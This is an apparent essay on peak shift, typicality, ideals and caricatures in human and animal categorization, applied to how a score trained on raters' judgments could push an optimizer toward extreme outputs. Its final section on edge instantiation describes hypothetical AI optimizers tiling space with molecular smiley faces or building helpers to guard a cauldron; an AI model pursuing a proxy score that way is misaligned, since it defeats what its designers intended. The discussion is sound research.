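The shift also depends on how widely inhibition spreads. Alcalá and colleagues cite evidence that it typically spreads more broadly than excitation. If the inhibition gradient in the example were twice as wide, the peak would be at 0.12 instead of 0.29. A broader contrast category had the same effect on the friendliness score.

Later theories reach a similar prediction without two separate gradients. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) explains a version in which each stimulus activates many overlapping elements, which can be pictured as cells tuned to slightly different colors. Elements that respond to both stimuli gain strength on rewarded trials and lose it on unrewarded ones. The elements that end up strongest are those with the greatest difference in activation between the two stimuli,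 and these lie past the rewarded stimulus, on the side away from the unrewarded one. If both stimuli activate their elements equally strongly and are one width apart, the difference is greatest 0.54 widths past the rewarded stimulus.

### Hanson's pigeons

H. M. Hanson first demonstrated peak shift in a short report in 1957 and a longer paper in 1959. He rewarded pigeons for pecking at a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometers (nm) and gave them nothing for pecking at a second light, which ranged from 555 to 590 nm across groups. The pigeons whose unrewarded light was 560 nm strongly preferred 540 nm to the 550 nm that had earned them food, according to Livesey and McLaren (2009) in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*. But their pecking fell sharply at 530 nm and shorter wavelengths.

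So the exaggeration was real but limited. The pigeons pecked less at 530 nm than at 540, although a pigeon that had learned "the shorter the wavelength, the better" would have pecked at least as much. The psychologist N. J. Mackintosh drew attention to this drop because extreme stimuli are often the easiest to classify by a rule. If an animal has learned to choose the lighter of two similar grays, an almost white card clearly fits the rule, yet many animals show little preference for it.

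Spence's theory correctly predicts the direction of the shift, but matching its size is harder. Hanson's pigeons were rewarded for pecking at a 550 nm light and not at a 560 nm light, and they preferred 540 nm. If inhibition is half as strong as excitation, the predicted peak always moves by less than the distance between the two stimuli. If they are equally strong, the shift can reach 10 nm when the gradients are about 15 nm wide. But the theory then predicts about two thirds as much pecking at 530 nm as at 540 nm, which fits the sharp decline observed rather poorly. Livesey and McLaren call Spence's analysis an "in-principle account" and credit the accurate numerical fits to later models that add learning from prediction errors.

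Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, note that peak shift occurs particularly when the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli are fairly similar, which agrees with the calculation for one and two widths. They also report signs of a shift at the other end, with the weakest response to a stimulus beyond the unrewarded one. Their paper is about tests of animals' moods, in which experimenters treat a strong response to an in-between stimulus as a sign of optimism. Some of that response could come from the two gradients rather than from mood.

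### People who find a rule

Human experiments with simple stimuli usually turn out differently. Livesey and McLaren list studies of location, pitch, weight, brightness and the tilt of lines in which people learned to sort two stimuli and then did best on the most extreme test stimuli. Someone who has learned that a dark gray square goes left and a slightly lighter one goes right makes the fewest mistakes with squares that are nearly black or nearly white. The obvious explanation is that people form a rule ("darker goes left"), which is easy to apply to extreme cases.

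Procedure alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Animals usually have one response to make or withhold, while people usually choose between two, but Blough (1973) gave pigeons two keys and still found a peak on each side. People also produce peaks when a rule is hard to find. Wills and Mackintosh (1998) found very similar peaks in pigeons and people using complicated patterns of abstract shapes, and other researchers have found a peak in people using computer-blended faces. Jones and McLaren (1999) taught people to sort two brightnesses of green. Accuracy normally rose all the way to the extremes, but it peaked near the trained stimuli if the experimenters halved the training or made the correct answer less predictable.

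Livesey and McLaren tried to make the rule hard to find when people learned to tell colors apart. In their first experiment, 32 people learned to press one key for a slightly yellow green and another for a slightly blue green. They did an unrelated task with patterns between colors so that they couldn't compare the colors directly. Accuracy was only 67% in the last quarter of training. The test then used 15 hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue, without feedback. In the first third of the test, accuracy was highest three steps out from the training colors and significantly lower six steps out, at the ends of the range. By the last third, accuracy no longer dropped at the ends.

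This experiment is not very strong by itself, because 13 of the 32 participants had learned too little to meet the researchers' usual standard, and the pattern was not statistically significant without them. The second experiment excluded such people from the start and asked participants at the end what difference, if any, they had noticed between the two training colors. Of the 74 people analyzed, 42 described the difference correctly, and their accuracy rose towards the extremes throughout the test. The other 32 people's accuracy at first peaked two steps out, with a significant drop at the third and last step, but that drop disappeared as the test went on.

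The most likely explanation is that the 32 people noticed how the colors varied once they saw the whole range, and switched to a rule. The researchers questioned them only afterwards, so their answers don't show when they switched. Nobody had told them that "bluer goes right" was correct, but Livesey and McLaren suggest they may have worked it out from which key they had tended to press.

Rules of this kind also have limits, unlike the friendliness score 2x. The researchers chose a range in which "yellower" and "bluer" made sense for every color. If the range had ended in orange and purple, they would have expected people using a rule to do worse at the ends, because the words would no longer fit.

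Not every study finds a clear shift when it averages over people. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed people a circle that usually came with an electric shock and, in some groups, another circle that never did. They then asked how strongly people expected a shock from circles of eleven sizes. Among people trained with both circles, the average expectation was highest for a circle two steps larger than the shock circle, but not reliably higher than for the shock circle itself. The safe circle was five steps from the shock circle, so Spence's theory would not predict much of a shift.

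The average in that study combined people who reported using different rules. Across all groups, 59 said they had used a linear rule such as "the bigger, the more likely", and 33 said they had gone by similarity. When a circle was three steps larger than the shock circle, people who reported a linear rule expected a shock much more than they did for the shock circle itself. Their expectations did not reliably drop for the very largest circles.

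Such mixtures complicate the human evidence for peak shift. According to a rule-based account that Alcalá and colleagues attribute to Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2018), the shifted peak in human data appears when some people use a linear rule and others go by similarity. Suppose half the people follow the excitation curve above, which peaks at the rewarded stimulus, and the other half's ratings rise by 0.2 per width. The average then peaks about 0.2 widths past the rewarded stimulus, although nobody's ratings peak there. A shifted group average therefore doesn't prove that any individual prefers a mild exaggeration.

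### Classifying a picture and rating how typical it is

A steady rise in accuracy could in principle come from similarity rather than a rule. If the gradients were very wide, the peak would lie beyond the most extreme stimulus in the test, and the experimenter would see only the rise toward it. Lee and Livesey found a way to separate the two explanations, because people with very wide gradients should find the extreme stimuli much like the ones they learned, while people using a rule should classify the extremes well but recognize that they look different.

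The researchers showed students pictures of nine colored circles, and the students learned by trial and error which were by an artist called Evan and which by one called Justin. One artist's circles might be slightly larger and bluer, and the other's smaller and greener. The researchers told each student whether size or color would probably help more. After 120 training pictures, the students were tested on pictures with more extreme sizes or colors. For each picture, they chose an artist and then rated how typical it was of that artist's collection. The researchers stressed in the instructions that these were separate judgments, and that a person could know who had made a picture even if it was unlike the earlier ones.

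Of the 184 students in the analysis, 95 had learned a rule that worked on every test picture. These students classified the most extreme pictures most accurately but rated them the least typical. Their typicality ratings fell steeply, whereas very wide gradients would have kept them high across the range.

An optimizer that chose pictures by how reliably these students named the right artist would return the biggest or bluest circles available, while one that used their typicality ratings would return something like the training pictures. The last section derived the same disagreement between a probability score and a similarity score from two bell curves. Here, the same people gave both rankings for the same pictures within a few seconds.

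The accuracy scores are only an indirect sign of confidence, though, because they measure how often students chose correctly. The students also had to choose between Evan and Justin. As with Égré's two-class classifiers, they could not answer that a picture with enormous circles looked like the work of neither.

This also limits what the result implies for Hampton's threshold model, in which membership never falls as typicality rises. Hampton's participants could say that an item wasn't in the category, but the students couldn't reject both artists. The students' choices seem to break the model's pattern, since their accuracy was highest where typicality was lowest. A fairer test would include a "neither artist" button, and membership might well drop at the extremes.

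The typicality ratings may also be specific to this task. The students were new to the two artists, so they probably rated how closely a picture resembled those they had seen. They might rate bullies or friendly replies differently, because they didn't learn those categories from 120 examples.

For the other 89 students, the rule was useful on only half of the test pictures. On the other half, someone who had learned to go by color, for example, would see pictures that differed only in size. When the useful feature did vary, accuracy rose just past the training pictures and then fell towards the extreme, but the fall narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold (p = 0.037, threshold 0.033). In an unplanned analysis, the peak was clear when the rule had been useless on the previous picture, while accuracy looked more like a steady rise when the rule had just worked. Afterwards,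 77 of the 89 could still pick out the correct difference between the artists. If the unplanned result holds up, people can know a rule and still fall back on similarity when they are unsure whether it applies.

### Unrewarded stimuli on both sides

In all these experiments, the alternatives lay on only one side of the trained stimulus, or each stimulus served as the other's alternative. Alcalá and colleagues placed alternatives on both sides. Their participants, recruited online, watched colored rectangles on a picture of a machine and pressed a button when they expected lightning. Lightning followed an aqua rectangle nine of the twelve times it appeared, and never followed a slightly greener or slightly bluer one. Participants then saw 15 colors from green to blue, one at a time, and rated how likely each was to lead to lightning.

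In the first experiment, which had 174 people in the final analysis, the average rating was highest for aqua and fell off on both sides. A second experiment used button presses instead of ratings and gave the same shape. No rule such as "the greener, the more likely" can work in this design, because the greener rectangle never brought lightning. Spence's theory also predicts a peak at the rewarded color. Adding a second inhibition gradient to the earlier example gives

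$$R(x)=e^{-x^2/2}-\tfrac12\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}-\tfrac12\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$$

which is largest at x = 0, with a value of 0.39.

Alcalá and colleagues describe the two inhibition gradients as canceling each other. In this example, only their effects on the peak's position cancel. One width from the rewarded stimulus, the net response is a tenth of its maximum, whereas excitation alone would be at 61% of its maximum. Contrast examples on both sides therefore keep the peak in place and narrow the curve.

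The study mainly tested whether a delay between a signal and its outcome makes people respond to a wider range of signals. The researchers did not expect a shift, and they fixed the peak at aqua in the statistical model they fitted to the ratings. The fitted model therefore can't show where the peak was, but the averages they plotted do. They also had no group with an unrewarded color on one side only, which would have shown whether these colors and instructions could produce a shift at all. Better evidence on that question may come from Ng, Lee and colleagues (2022), who the researchers say found no peak shift in people trained with this two-sided design.

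Participants were also more likely to mistake a rectangle for the aqua one if it was greener than if it was bluer, even though the researchers had chosen hue values that put the two unrewarded colors equally far from aqua. They suspect that the greens were harder to tell apart. Examples spaced equally on a designer's scale may not be equally easy for the people or programs learning from them to distinguish.

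### Supernormal stimuli

Some animals prefer exaggerations even though no experimenter has trained them to. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red patch on the parent's yellow bill. Niko Tinbergen, who helped found the study of animal behavior in the wild, reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head. He and his students also gave birds plaster eggs, and most preferred those that were larger, more brightly colored or more strongly marked than their own. Small songbirds that laid pale blue eggs with gray dapples would try to sit on a bright blue dummy with black spots, even when it was so large that they kept sliding off.

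The gull experiments are less solid than textbooks suggest. In the usual version, summarized by Acronym Required (2009), chicks peck more vigorously at a red spot than at a spot of black or another color. The biologist Carel ten Cate went back to the original data and documented how Tinbergen changed his account of the experiments over the years. According to the abstract, reprinted by Machteld (2013), ten Cate relates those changes to the scientific debates of the time and to expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to find what they expect. A news report in *Nature*, quoted in *Taking science on faith* (2009), compared the study to "an anecdote that became slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story". Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) also repeated and extended the experiments in *Tinbergen revisited*.

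This criticism concerns the patch's color, presence and position, so it does not directly refute the rod result. But that result came from the same line of work, so relying on its exact pecking rates would be unwise. The observations of birds with oversized eggs don't depend on the gull data.

Supernormal stimuli resemble peak shift, and some writers treat them as the same thing. One difference is that Hanson chose the unrewarded light himself, so he could predict which way the peak should move. Nobody knows what the contrast category for a songbird's egg was, or whether there was one. It might have been pebbles, or smaller eggs that were less likely to hatch. Someone free to choose the contrast category afterwards could explain a preference for almost any exaggeration.

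The exaggeration also differs in size. Hanson's pigeons lost interest within 20 nm of the light that had been paired with food, whereas the songbirds chose eggs too large for them to incubate. The songbirds' ancestors had probably never encountered eggs that size, so a preference for larger eggs would have done them no harm.

The red rod exaggerates the redness and contrast of the gull's bill and leaves out the rest of the bird. If the category is "parent", people would call the rod a non-instance, while the giant blue egg is closer to a caricature. We can't tell from an animal's strong response whether a stimulus is a caricature or a non-instance.

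The underlying mechanisms may still have much in common. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, by Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist, points out that in both innate and learned behavior, most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response but some strengthen it. Their later review, *A century of generalization* (2003), concludes that the patterns are largely the same in animals as distantly related as insects and birds. It suggests that nervous systems share some general properties, or that there are only a few good ways to deal with novelty.

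*The Geometry of Stimulus Control* represents each stimulus as a pattern of activity in the animal's sensory receptors, which suggests one reason why some gradients peak and others keep rising. Changing the wavelength of a light reduces activity in some receptors and increases it in others. When the light is far enough from the trained color, few of the receptors that the animal learned to respond to are still active, so the response should fall. A larger egg or a brighter light mostly adds to the existing activity, so the response could keep growing until the receptors reach their limit, even if the animal had never learned to tell the stimulus from anything else.

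The shock experiment by Gao and colleagues is weak evidence of this in people. Half of the participants saw a circle paired with a shock but never saw a safe one. On average, they still expected a shock most from a circle three steps larger than the original, although the difference between the two was too small to be reliable. So if a score rises with size or loudness, a designer can't assume that the contrast examples are the cause, but could check by training a second version without them.

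## How to find out which examples people judge best

Lee and Livesey's students rated the most extreme pictures least typical, but people don't always think the middle of a category is best. If engineers train a score on people's judgments, it will tend to be highest near whatever example the judges treated as best, whether average or extreme.

### Averages and ideals

Someone on a diet may want food with as little fat as possible. A food with no fat is then a better example of "foods to eat on a diet" than one with the average amount for that category. Psychologists call zero fat an *ideal* for this category, meaning the extreme that would best serve the category's purpose, even if few or no members reach it.

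Lawrence Barsalou compared ideals with averages as predictors of how good an example people judge something to be in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985). Closeness to an ideal predicted these judgments both in common categories, such as birds, and in categories built around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. So did people's sense of how often they came across the thing as a member of the category. Similarity to the average member predicted the judgments only in common categories.

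Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, turned these ideas into formulas. They placed the items of each category on a map with several dimensions, where items that people consider similar lie close together. An ideal is a direction v on this map, and an item at x is typical to the extent that it lies far along that direction:

$$T_{ideal}(x)=\frac{x\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

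They compared this with two formulas based on similarity. One uses the item's similarity to the category's average. The other, the *exemplar model*, adds up its similarity to every known member y, where d is distance on the map:

$$T_{exemplar}(x)=\sum_y e^{-d(x,y)}$$

An optimizer could increase the first formula's score without limit by moving further along v. The other two formulas each have a maximum, though not always at the same point. For example, if four members lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, their average is 3.25, where there is no member. The exemplar formula gives a score of 1.74 to the member at 1 but only 0.43 to the average.

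The researchers tested the formulas on 11 common categories and on 10 that serve a purpose, such as "things you rescue from a burning house". About 30 people rated how good an example each item was. Nine categories of each kind gave a consistent result regardless of how many dimensions the map had. Of these, the ideal formula did best in seven of the purpose-built categories and in one common category, birds. The exemplar formula did best in the other eight common categories.

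These results suggest that an optimizer for a common category should return something from a crowded part of the map, while one for a purpose-built category should return an extreme example. But people in the study rated only familiar things, about 20 to 30 per category, and a linear trend that fits those may not hold for more extreme cases, such as a pebble, which contains no fat but which people wouldn't call a good diet food.

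Researchers also dispute how the question should be worded. According to *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?* (Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, 2019), the psychologists Kim and Murphy suspected that adults asked to "pick the best example" sometimes take it to mean "pick the best one". When Kim and Murphy guarded against this, adults preferred average examples even in goal-based categories. Voorspoels and colleagues had asked people to rate examples from "very bad" to "very good", so some of their support for ideals could come from the same misunderstanding. The same scale gave a different pattern for common categories, but that is a weak defense. The misunderstanding might have little effect on those categories, since it is hard to say what the best reptile, for example, would be.

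The choice of judges matters too. For tree experts, extreme height is a better predictor of a good example than similarity to the average tree. Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2008), in *Modeling Typicality*, cite this as evidence that even a common category can have an ideal for people who know it well.

### Categories learned against each other

A caricature can look like an ideal because both have extreme values. Voorspoels and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether the extreme depends on other categories. The shop's judges should choose the same reply whether the alternatives are curt or gushing if they value warmth itself, but their choice should change with the alternatives if they think of "friendly" as "not curt".

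In the 2008 study, the researchers made one map of 129 animals and another of 166 artifacts, each covering several related categories. They then had a computer place each category's prototype wherever it best predicted people's typicality ratings. On maps with three or more dimensions, this prototype predicted the ratings better than either the average or the exemplar model in all 11 categories. For most categories, it lay farther from the neighboring categories than the average did. On this account, the best bird is slightly less like a mammal or a fish than the average bird is.

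The result is suggestive, but a prototype that can be placed anywhere has an advantage in fitting the data over one fixed at the average. The researchers gave all three formulas the same number of adjustable parameters, but that doesn't make them equally flexible, and in their 2010 paper they switched to a method that penalizes flexibility. They also checked the direction of the shift only on two-dimensional maps, which represent the similarities less accurately than maps with more dimensions.

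Many everyday objects that are typical of their own category are also unlike members of other categories. A typical chair, for example, closely resembles other chairs and has little in common with tables. Rosch and Mervis expected the most prototypical items of a category to share the fewest features with other categories. To measure how similarity to one category and difference from others each affect people's judgments, researchers need to control both the members of a category and its neighboring categories.

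The psychologist Robert Goldstone had shown that caricatures can have an advantage when people learn categories in relation to each other. In one experiment in this line of work, the experimenters blended photographs of two bald men in equal steps to make a row of ten faces. 62 students learned to sort the five faces at one end of the row as "club members" and the other five as "not club members". They did 600 trials and were told after each one whether they were right.

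In each group of five, the middle face is the group's average, and the face at the end of the row is its caricature in a mild sense, because it is least like the other group. The end face is still within the ordinary range, since the students saw it as often as any other face.

In a second experiment, 66 students studied one group of faces first and the other afterwards, then sorted all ten without feedback. The percentages of correct answers were:

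| Group of faces | End face | Middle face |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "club" | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| First experiment, "not club" | 78.6 | 68.6 |
| Second experiment, learned first | 67.1 | 70.0 |
| Second experiment, learned second | 73.3 | 68.1 |

We would expect fewer mistakes on end faces in either group, because they are further from the dividing line. But distance can't explain why the end face had a ten-point advantage in the "not club" group and almost none in the "club" group, since the experimenters swapped the labels and the order for half of the students. The difference fits the idea that people represent a category by what sets it apart if they learn it as the negation of another category or after another one. In the first experiment, the end faces' overall advantage also grew with practice, from 2.6 points in the first half to 8.6 in the second.

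These percentages measure how often the students sorted faces correctly. The students never said which face was the best example of a club member, and the pictures of Evan's and Justin's circles show that sorting accuracy and judgments of the best example can differ. The experiment does show that the label and the order of teaching can change how people treat an extreme case, even when the examples stay the same.

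### The fastest cheetah

Foster-Hanson and Rhodes asked people directly for the most representative example, and separately for the best one. The counts given for their three studies add up to 659 people, although the total in the abstract is 669. They recruited the children, who were between 5 and 10, at the American Museum of Natural History in New York.

In the first study, people saw five drawings of each of eight animals, ordered by a characteristic feature, such as cheetahs from slowest to fastest and skunks from least to most stinky. Half the participants gave a prize to the best one. The other half chose one to put in a book for someone who knew nothing about the animal. For the children, this reader was a puppet from another planet.

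Five- and six-year-olds chose extreme animals for the book as readily as for the prize. Older children and adults also chose extreme animals for the prize, but more average ones for the book. People's inferences changed with age in the same way. Participants heard that the fastest cheetah had one unfamiliar property and the average cheetah had another, then guessed which property a new cheetah would have. The youngest children chose the fastest cheetah's property 65% of the time, seven- and eight-year-olds 41%, and adults 10%.

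A book for beginners might call for an unusually distinctive cheetah, so that readers don't confuse it with a lion. Participants in the second study were therefore asked for the "real cheetah-y cheetah", after practicing with lamps and chairs. Their choices showed the same shift from extreme to average, and by age nine or ten the children's choices did not differ reliably from the adults'. However, the youngest children no longer reliably preferred to generalize from the extreme animal (52%, about chance).

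Adults still showed some preference for extremes. The third study used invented animals, such as "tulvers", that varied in a feature such as snout length. With no further information, people of all ages chose an animal near the middle of the five. When they heard that the feature served a need of the species, for example that a longer snout helped the animal dig for food, people of all ages shifted their choices toward the most useful extreme. For some animals this was the smallest size, because smaller ears were better for hiding.

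Ideals explain this more easily than a preference for large or striking features does. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose extremes to tell categories apart. Some participants encountered a second invented species that differed from the first in the same feature, and its presence moved their choices very slightly away from the most distinctive animal.

### Testing the likelihood ratio

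Tenenbaum and Griffiths' account of representativeness makes a definite prediction about that second species. Suppose the five snout lengths are equally common among tulvers, and the second species usually has longer snouts. The table below gives made-up frequencies, and its last column is the logarithm of the ratio, with the second species as the only alternative.

| Snout | Tulvers | Second species | Ratio | Representativeness |
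|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 20% | 1% | 20 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| 5 (longest) | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The shortest-snouted tulver should be the most representative, because a snout that short is strong evidence that the animal is a tulver rather than one of the others. Similarly, in Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotypes, a retiree is the typical Floridian because retirees make up a larger share of the population in Florida than elsewhere.

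Participants in the cheetah study didn't choose as predicted. On a scale from 1 (the most distinctive animal) to 5 (the most useful), their average choice was 3.74 when the second species was present and 3.59 when it was absent, a tiny and barely statistically significant difference. Foster-Hanson and Rhodes don't think this refutes contrast effects in general. The second species had no name and looked much like the first, and nobody checked whether participants thought of it as a separate kind. But in the face experiments, the students had to tell the two groups apart.

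The ratio could still account for the effect of usefulness if learning what a snout is for changes people's beliefs about how common long snouts are. Suppose children come to think that 60% of tulvers have the longest snout and 10% have each of the other four lengths. If all five lengths are equally common among animals in general, and the children compare tulvers with those animals, the longest snout has a ratio of 3 and every other length has a ratio of 0.5. The longest-snouted tulver is then the most representative because the children believe that length is the most common among tulvers.

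Foster-Hanson, Ziska and Rhodes (2025), in *How Cultural Input Shapes The Development Of Idealized Biological Prototypes*, studied how 281 US children responded to the way adults talk about animals. The children expected the features that best served an animal's needs to be more common in its species. They did not explicitly disapprove of animals that lacked these features, so they don't seem to have simply confused how animals are with how they ought to be.

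The study also found that seven- and eight-year-olds chose members of invented species closer to the average as prototypical if they heard a teacher correct a sweeping statement about the species and explain that different versions of a feature are useful for different things. A second experiment showed that the explanation produced the effect and that correcting the statement added nothing. The results were mixed for familiar animals, presumably because the children already had firmer ideas about them.

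A company that writes guidelines for human raters is in a position similar to the teacher's. If the guidelines explain only what warmth is good for, raters may think the warmest reply is the most representative. Explaining when a brief or reserved reply serves a customer better might move their judgments toward the middle. None of these studies tested this on raters, and adults with settled ideas about friendliness may be as hard to shift as children who already know about cheetahs.

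### Likeness and appeal in faces

Newspaper caricatures are easy to recognize, which has led some researchers to suspect that an exaggerated face looks more like its subject than an accurate one does. *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* (Anderson and Livingstone, 2024) cites earlier work which found that people who know a face better choose a more exaggerated version as the best photographic likeness. Caricatures also lose their advantage in recognition tests when the faces are relatively unfamiliar. A viewer who doesn't know the ordinary face can't tell which features the artist has exaggerated.

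Balas, Sandford and Ritchie (2023), in *Not the norm*, tested whether a blend of many photographs of a person is a better likeness than the individual photographs, as it would be if likeness meant closeness to the average. They chose celebrities who were well known in either the United States or Britain, blended 30 photographs of each, and asked 73 people in each country to rate the likeness of the originals and the blends from 1 to 7.

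Participants rated the blends lower than the originals. The American averages were 2.52 for the blends and 4.99 for the originals. The British averages were much closer, at 4.33 and 4.66, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Photographs that looked more like the blend tended to get higher likeness ratings, with a correlation between 0.21 and 0.46 for the American celebrities and between 0.56 and 0.72 for the British ones. These correlations were much weaker than the agreement between people who knew the celebrities and people who didn't about which photographs resembled the blend.

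Part of the gap may come from the difference between the tasks. People judge likeness by comparing a picture with a memory, but they judge resemblance to the blend by comparing two pictures on a screen. Balas and colleagues also suggest that people who know a face well remember several typical versions of it, such as one for each characteristic expression. A single average would then fall between them, like the empty spot at 3.25 in the earlier example. The result shows that the average can be a poor example even when nothing else in the category is extreme, but given these explanations, it doesn't prove that a good likeness is exaggerated.

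A good likeness isn't necessarily a pleasing picture, either. V. S. Ramachandran and William Hirstein argued in 1999 that "all art is caricature" and used peak shift to explain why. They proposed that when an artist exaggerates a subject's distinctive features, the brain areas that respond to them become more active than they would for the subject itself, and the viewer has a stronger esthetic response.

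Anderson and Livingstone tested this on photographs of 20 celebrities. They marked the positions of the facial features and compared them with an average face of the same sex and age group. If m is a feature's position in the average face and x its position in the celebrity's, the new position is

$$x_k=m+k\,(x-m)$$

At k = 1 the face is unchanged, and at k = 1.3 every marked feature is 30% further from the average. Values below 1 bring the features closer to the average. The 36 participants saw pairs of versions of the same celebrity, with k between 0.55 and 1.45, and chose the more appealing portrayal of that person.

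The more exaggerated a face was, the less often people chose it. The model fitted to their choices predicts a 31% chance that someone would pick the version with k = 1.3 over the original. Knowing the celebrity well made no reliable difference. Making a face 30% more ordinary had no clear effect, although the version with k = 0.55 was less popular than the original.

The researchers considered several ways they might have missed a benefit from exaggeration. Preference was already falling at k = 1.08, which people could barely distinguish from the original, and this is evidence against a benefit from very small exaggerations. A pilot study with 17 people and three unknown faces showed the same decline, so the result doesn't seem to depend on celebrities having unusually attractive faces. Implausibility alone doesn't explain the decline either, because for 11 of the 20 celebrities, the typical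 participant thought that even the most exaggerated version available could occur in real life.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that exaggerating a face makes a picture of it more appealing. It doesn't settle what happens in painting, where viewers don't expect a photographic record. The computer also exaggerated every marked feature by the same proportion, whereas an artist would choose which ones to exaggerate. We can learn little from it about peak shift as a cause, because the researchers found no reliable shift when they tried to produce one with rectangles of different widths.

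Portrait painters do exaggerate, but not in the way the theory predicts. Anderson and Livingstone cite a study of portraits in which artists tended to make the eyes rounder and the lower face less round. A caricaturist would make round eyes rounder and narrow eyes narrower. Changing sitters' faces in the same direction looks more like painting toward an ideal, perhaps to flatter the customer.

### Three questions to put to judges

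A designer who asks "Which is the best friendly reply?" could get an answer about membership, typicality or preference, and won't know which. It is safer to ask separately "Is this a friendly reply?", "How typical is it of friendly replies?" and "Would you want to send this one?" Suppose the shop does so, and its judges think of friendliness as an ideal, so that a warmer reply is always a better example. Their answers might look like this:

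| Reply | Friendly? | Typicality, 1 to 7 | Would send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's on the van now" | 99% | 5.4 | 94% |
| The same reply, but the parcel is lost | 97% | 5.4 | 3% |
| Four paragraphs of praise with hearts | 96% | 6.6 | 12% |
| "Parcel arrives by four, thanks" | 62% | 3.1 | 71% |
| "Friend" two hundred times | 4% | 1.2 | 0% |

These judges would rank the caricature as the most representative reply, but almost none of them would send it. Most would be happy to use the fourth reply, even though it is a doubtful member of the category. An optimizer trained on the middle column would produce hearts, even though the judges answered honestly and the score matched their answers perfectly.

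The designer needs yes-or-no answers as well as typicality ratings, because a rating of 3.1 doesn't show whether people would include the item in the category. This holds even though the first two questions may measure the same thing. Barsalou (1983) described a single continuum from prototypical members through unclear cases to prototypical nonmembers, and Hampton's threshold model also derives both answers from one scale. The designer would still need the yes-or-no answers to find where on that scale membership begins.

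The third question needs the most context. In the cheetah study, people were slightly less inclined to give the prize to an extreme animal if its extreme feature was unpleasant for humans, such as a skunk's stink. Unpleasantness had no effect on which animal they called representative. But they still usually gave the prize for best skunk to a very stinky one, presumably because they took "best" to mean best at being a skunk. To find out which skunk people would like to live next to, a researcher would have to ask that specifically.

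Foster-Hanson and Rhodes asked different people the prize question and the representativeness question, which keeps one answer from influencing the other. Lee and Livesey asked the same students two questions after explaining how they differed. Either approach seems reasonable, but it is clearly unreasonable to rely on the word "best" to convey the difference. When engineers ask only which of two outputs is better, a preference for typical-sounding text can affect the answers even though no one asked about typicality.

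High agreement among judges doesn't show that they were asked the right question. In the 2010 study by Voorspoels and colleagues, the average ratings of about 30 people for the purpose-built categories had an estimated reliability between 0.94 and 0.98. This means that another 30 people would have given nearly the same averages, even if everyone in both groups had taken "good example" to mean "good thing".

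The judges also need to see cases as extreme as the ones an optimizer could produce. Foster-Hanson and Rhodes wonder whether people would find a giraffe more representative if its neck were so long that its body couldn't support it. Their participants chose among five plausible animals, so we can't tell whether those who chose the longest neck would have chosen an even longer one.

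## How to test what a model's most category-like image looks like

An optimizer can set every pixel of an image, so it has many more options than a person choosing among five drawings of an animal. Researchers have used optimizers this way for more than a decade on programs trained to recognize digits, animals and household objects, so there are pictures to compare with the predictions.

### Edge instantiation

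Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, predicts that such searches will usually produce strange results. The entry *Edge instantiation* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, explains the idea. A designer has an outcome in mind and gives an optimizer a score on which that outcome does well. According to the entry, most scores that people might try reach their maximum at an extreme edge of what is possible. The result looks like a very unnatural case of the intended thing, or like no case at all.

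The standard example comes from an exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful machine rewarded for smiles would fill space with molecular smiley faces. Halving the diameter of each face makes room for eight times as many.

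But this score is a count. A molecule-sized face isn't smilier than a normal one, so shrinking faces wouldn't help an optimizer find the single best smiling face. Arbital also cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. This too depends on a trade-off between the two. Smaller faces leave room for more of them, but if color doesn't affect the number, the color can stay wherever the search began.

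Using a score that stops rising past a threshold doesn't necessarily prevent extremes. In the entry's example, a machine scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise. Because the machine can't be certain of success, it could still raise its chance from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. This matters less for a single finished image, because a program can calculate its score exactly.

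Hibbard answered in 2006 that such an advanced machine would recognize expressions better than people do and wouldn't mistake a molecular picture for a smile. That would be a good answer if accuracy on ordinary faces carried over to anything an optimizer might build, and experiments can test whether it does. Arbital presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis, and it doesn't hold for every score, since similarity to a prototype is highest at the prototype.

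### The faciest possible thing

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) used faces to question a related worry, that human values are fragile because leaving out one component could ruin the whole. She pointed out that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face with no nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. She showed eight unselected portraits from a website that generates pictures of people who don't exist, though she recalled once seeing a face made of neon green goo.

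Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied that people should instead ask these programs for the "faciest possible thing". The argument that followed was mostly about what that would mean.

The website draws *samples*. Its generator turns a list of random numbers, called the *latent*, into an image, and each new list gives a new face. A good generator produces different kinds of ordinary faces about as often as they normally occur, so Grace's eight portraits are good evidence that the program had learned what faces look like. They can't show what a search for the highest-scoring image would find, because the website doesn't do that search.

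One commenter took "faciest" to mean the generator's most probable point. The numbers in the latent usually follow normal distributions centered on zero, so the latent with the highest density is all zeros. The commenter posted the image StyleGAN2-ADA produces from that latent and described such images as perfectly normal human faces. The posted image is the closest thing in the dispute to a picture of a prototype.

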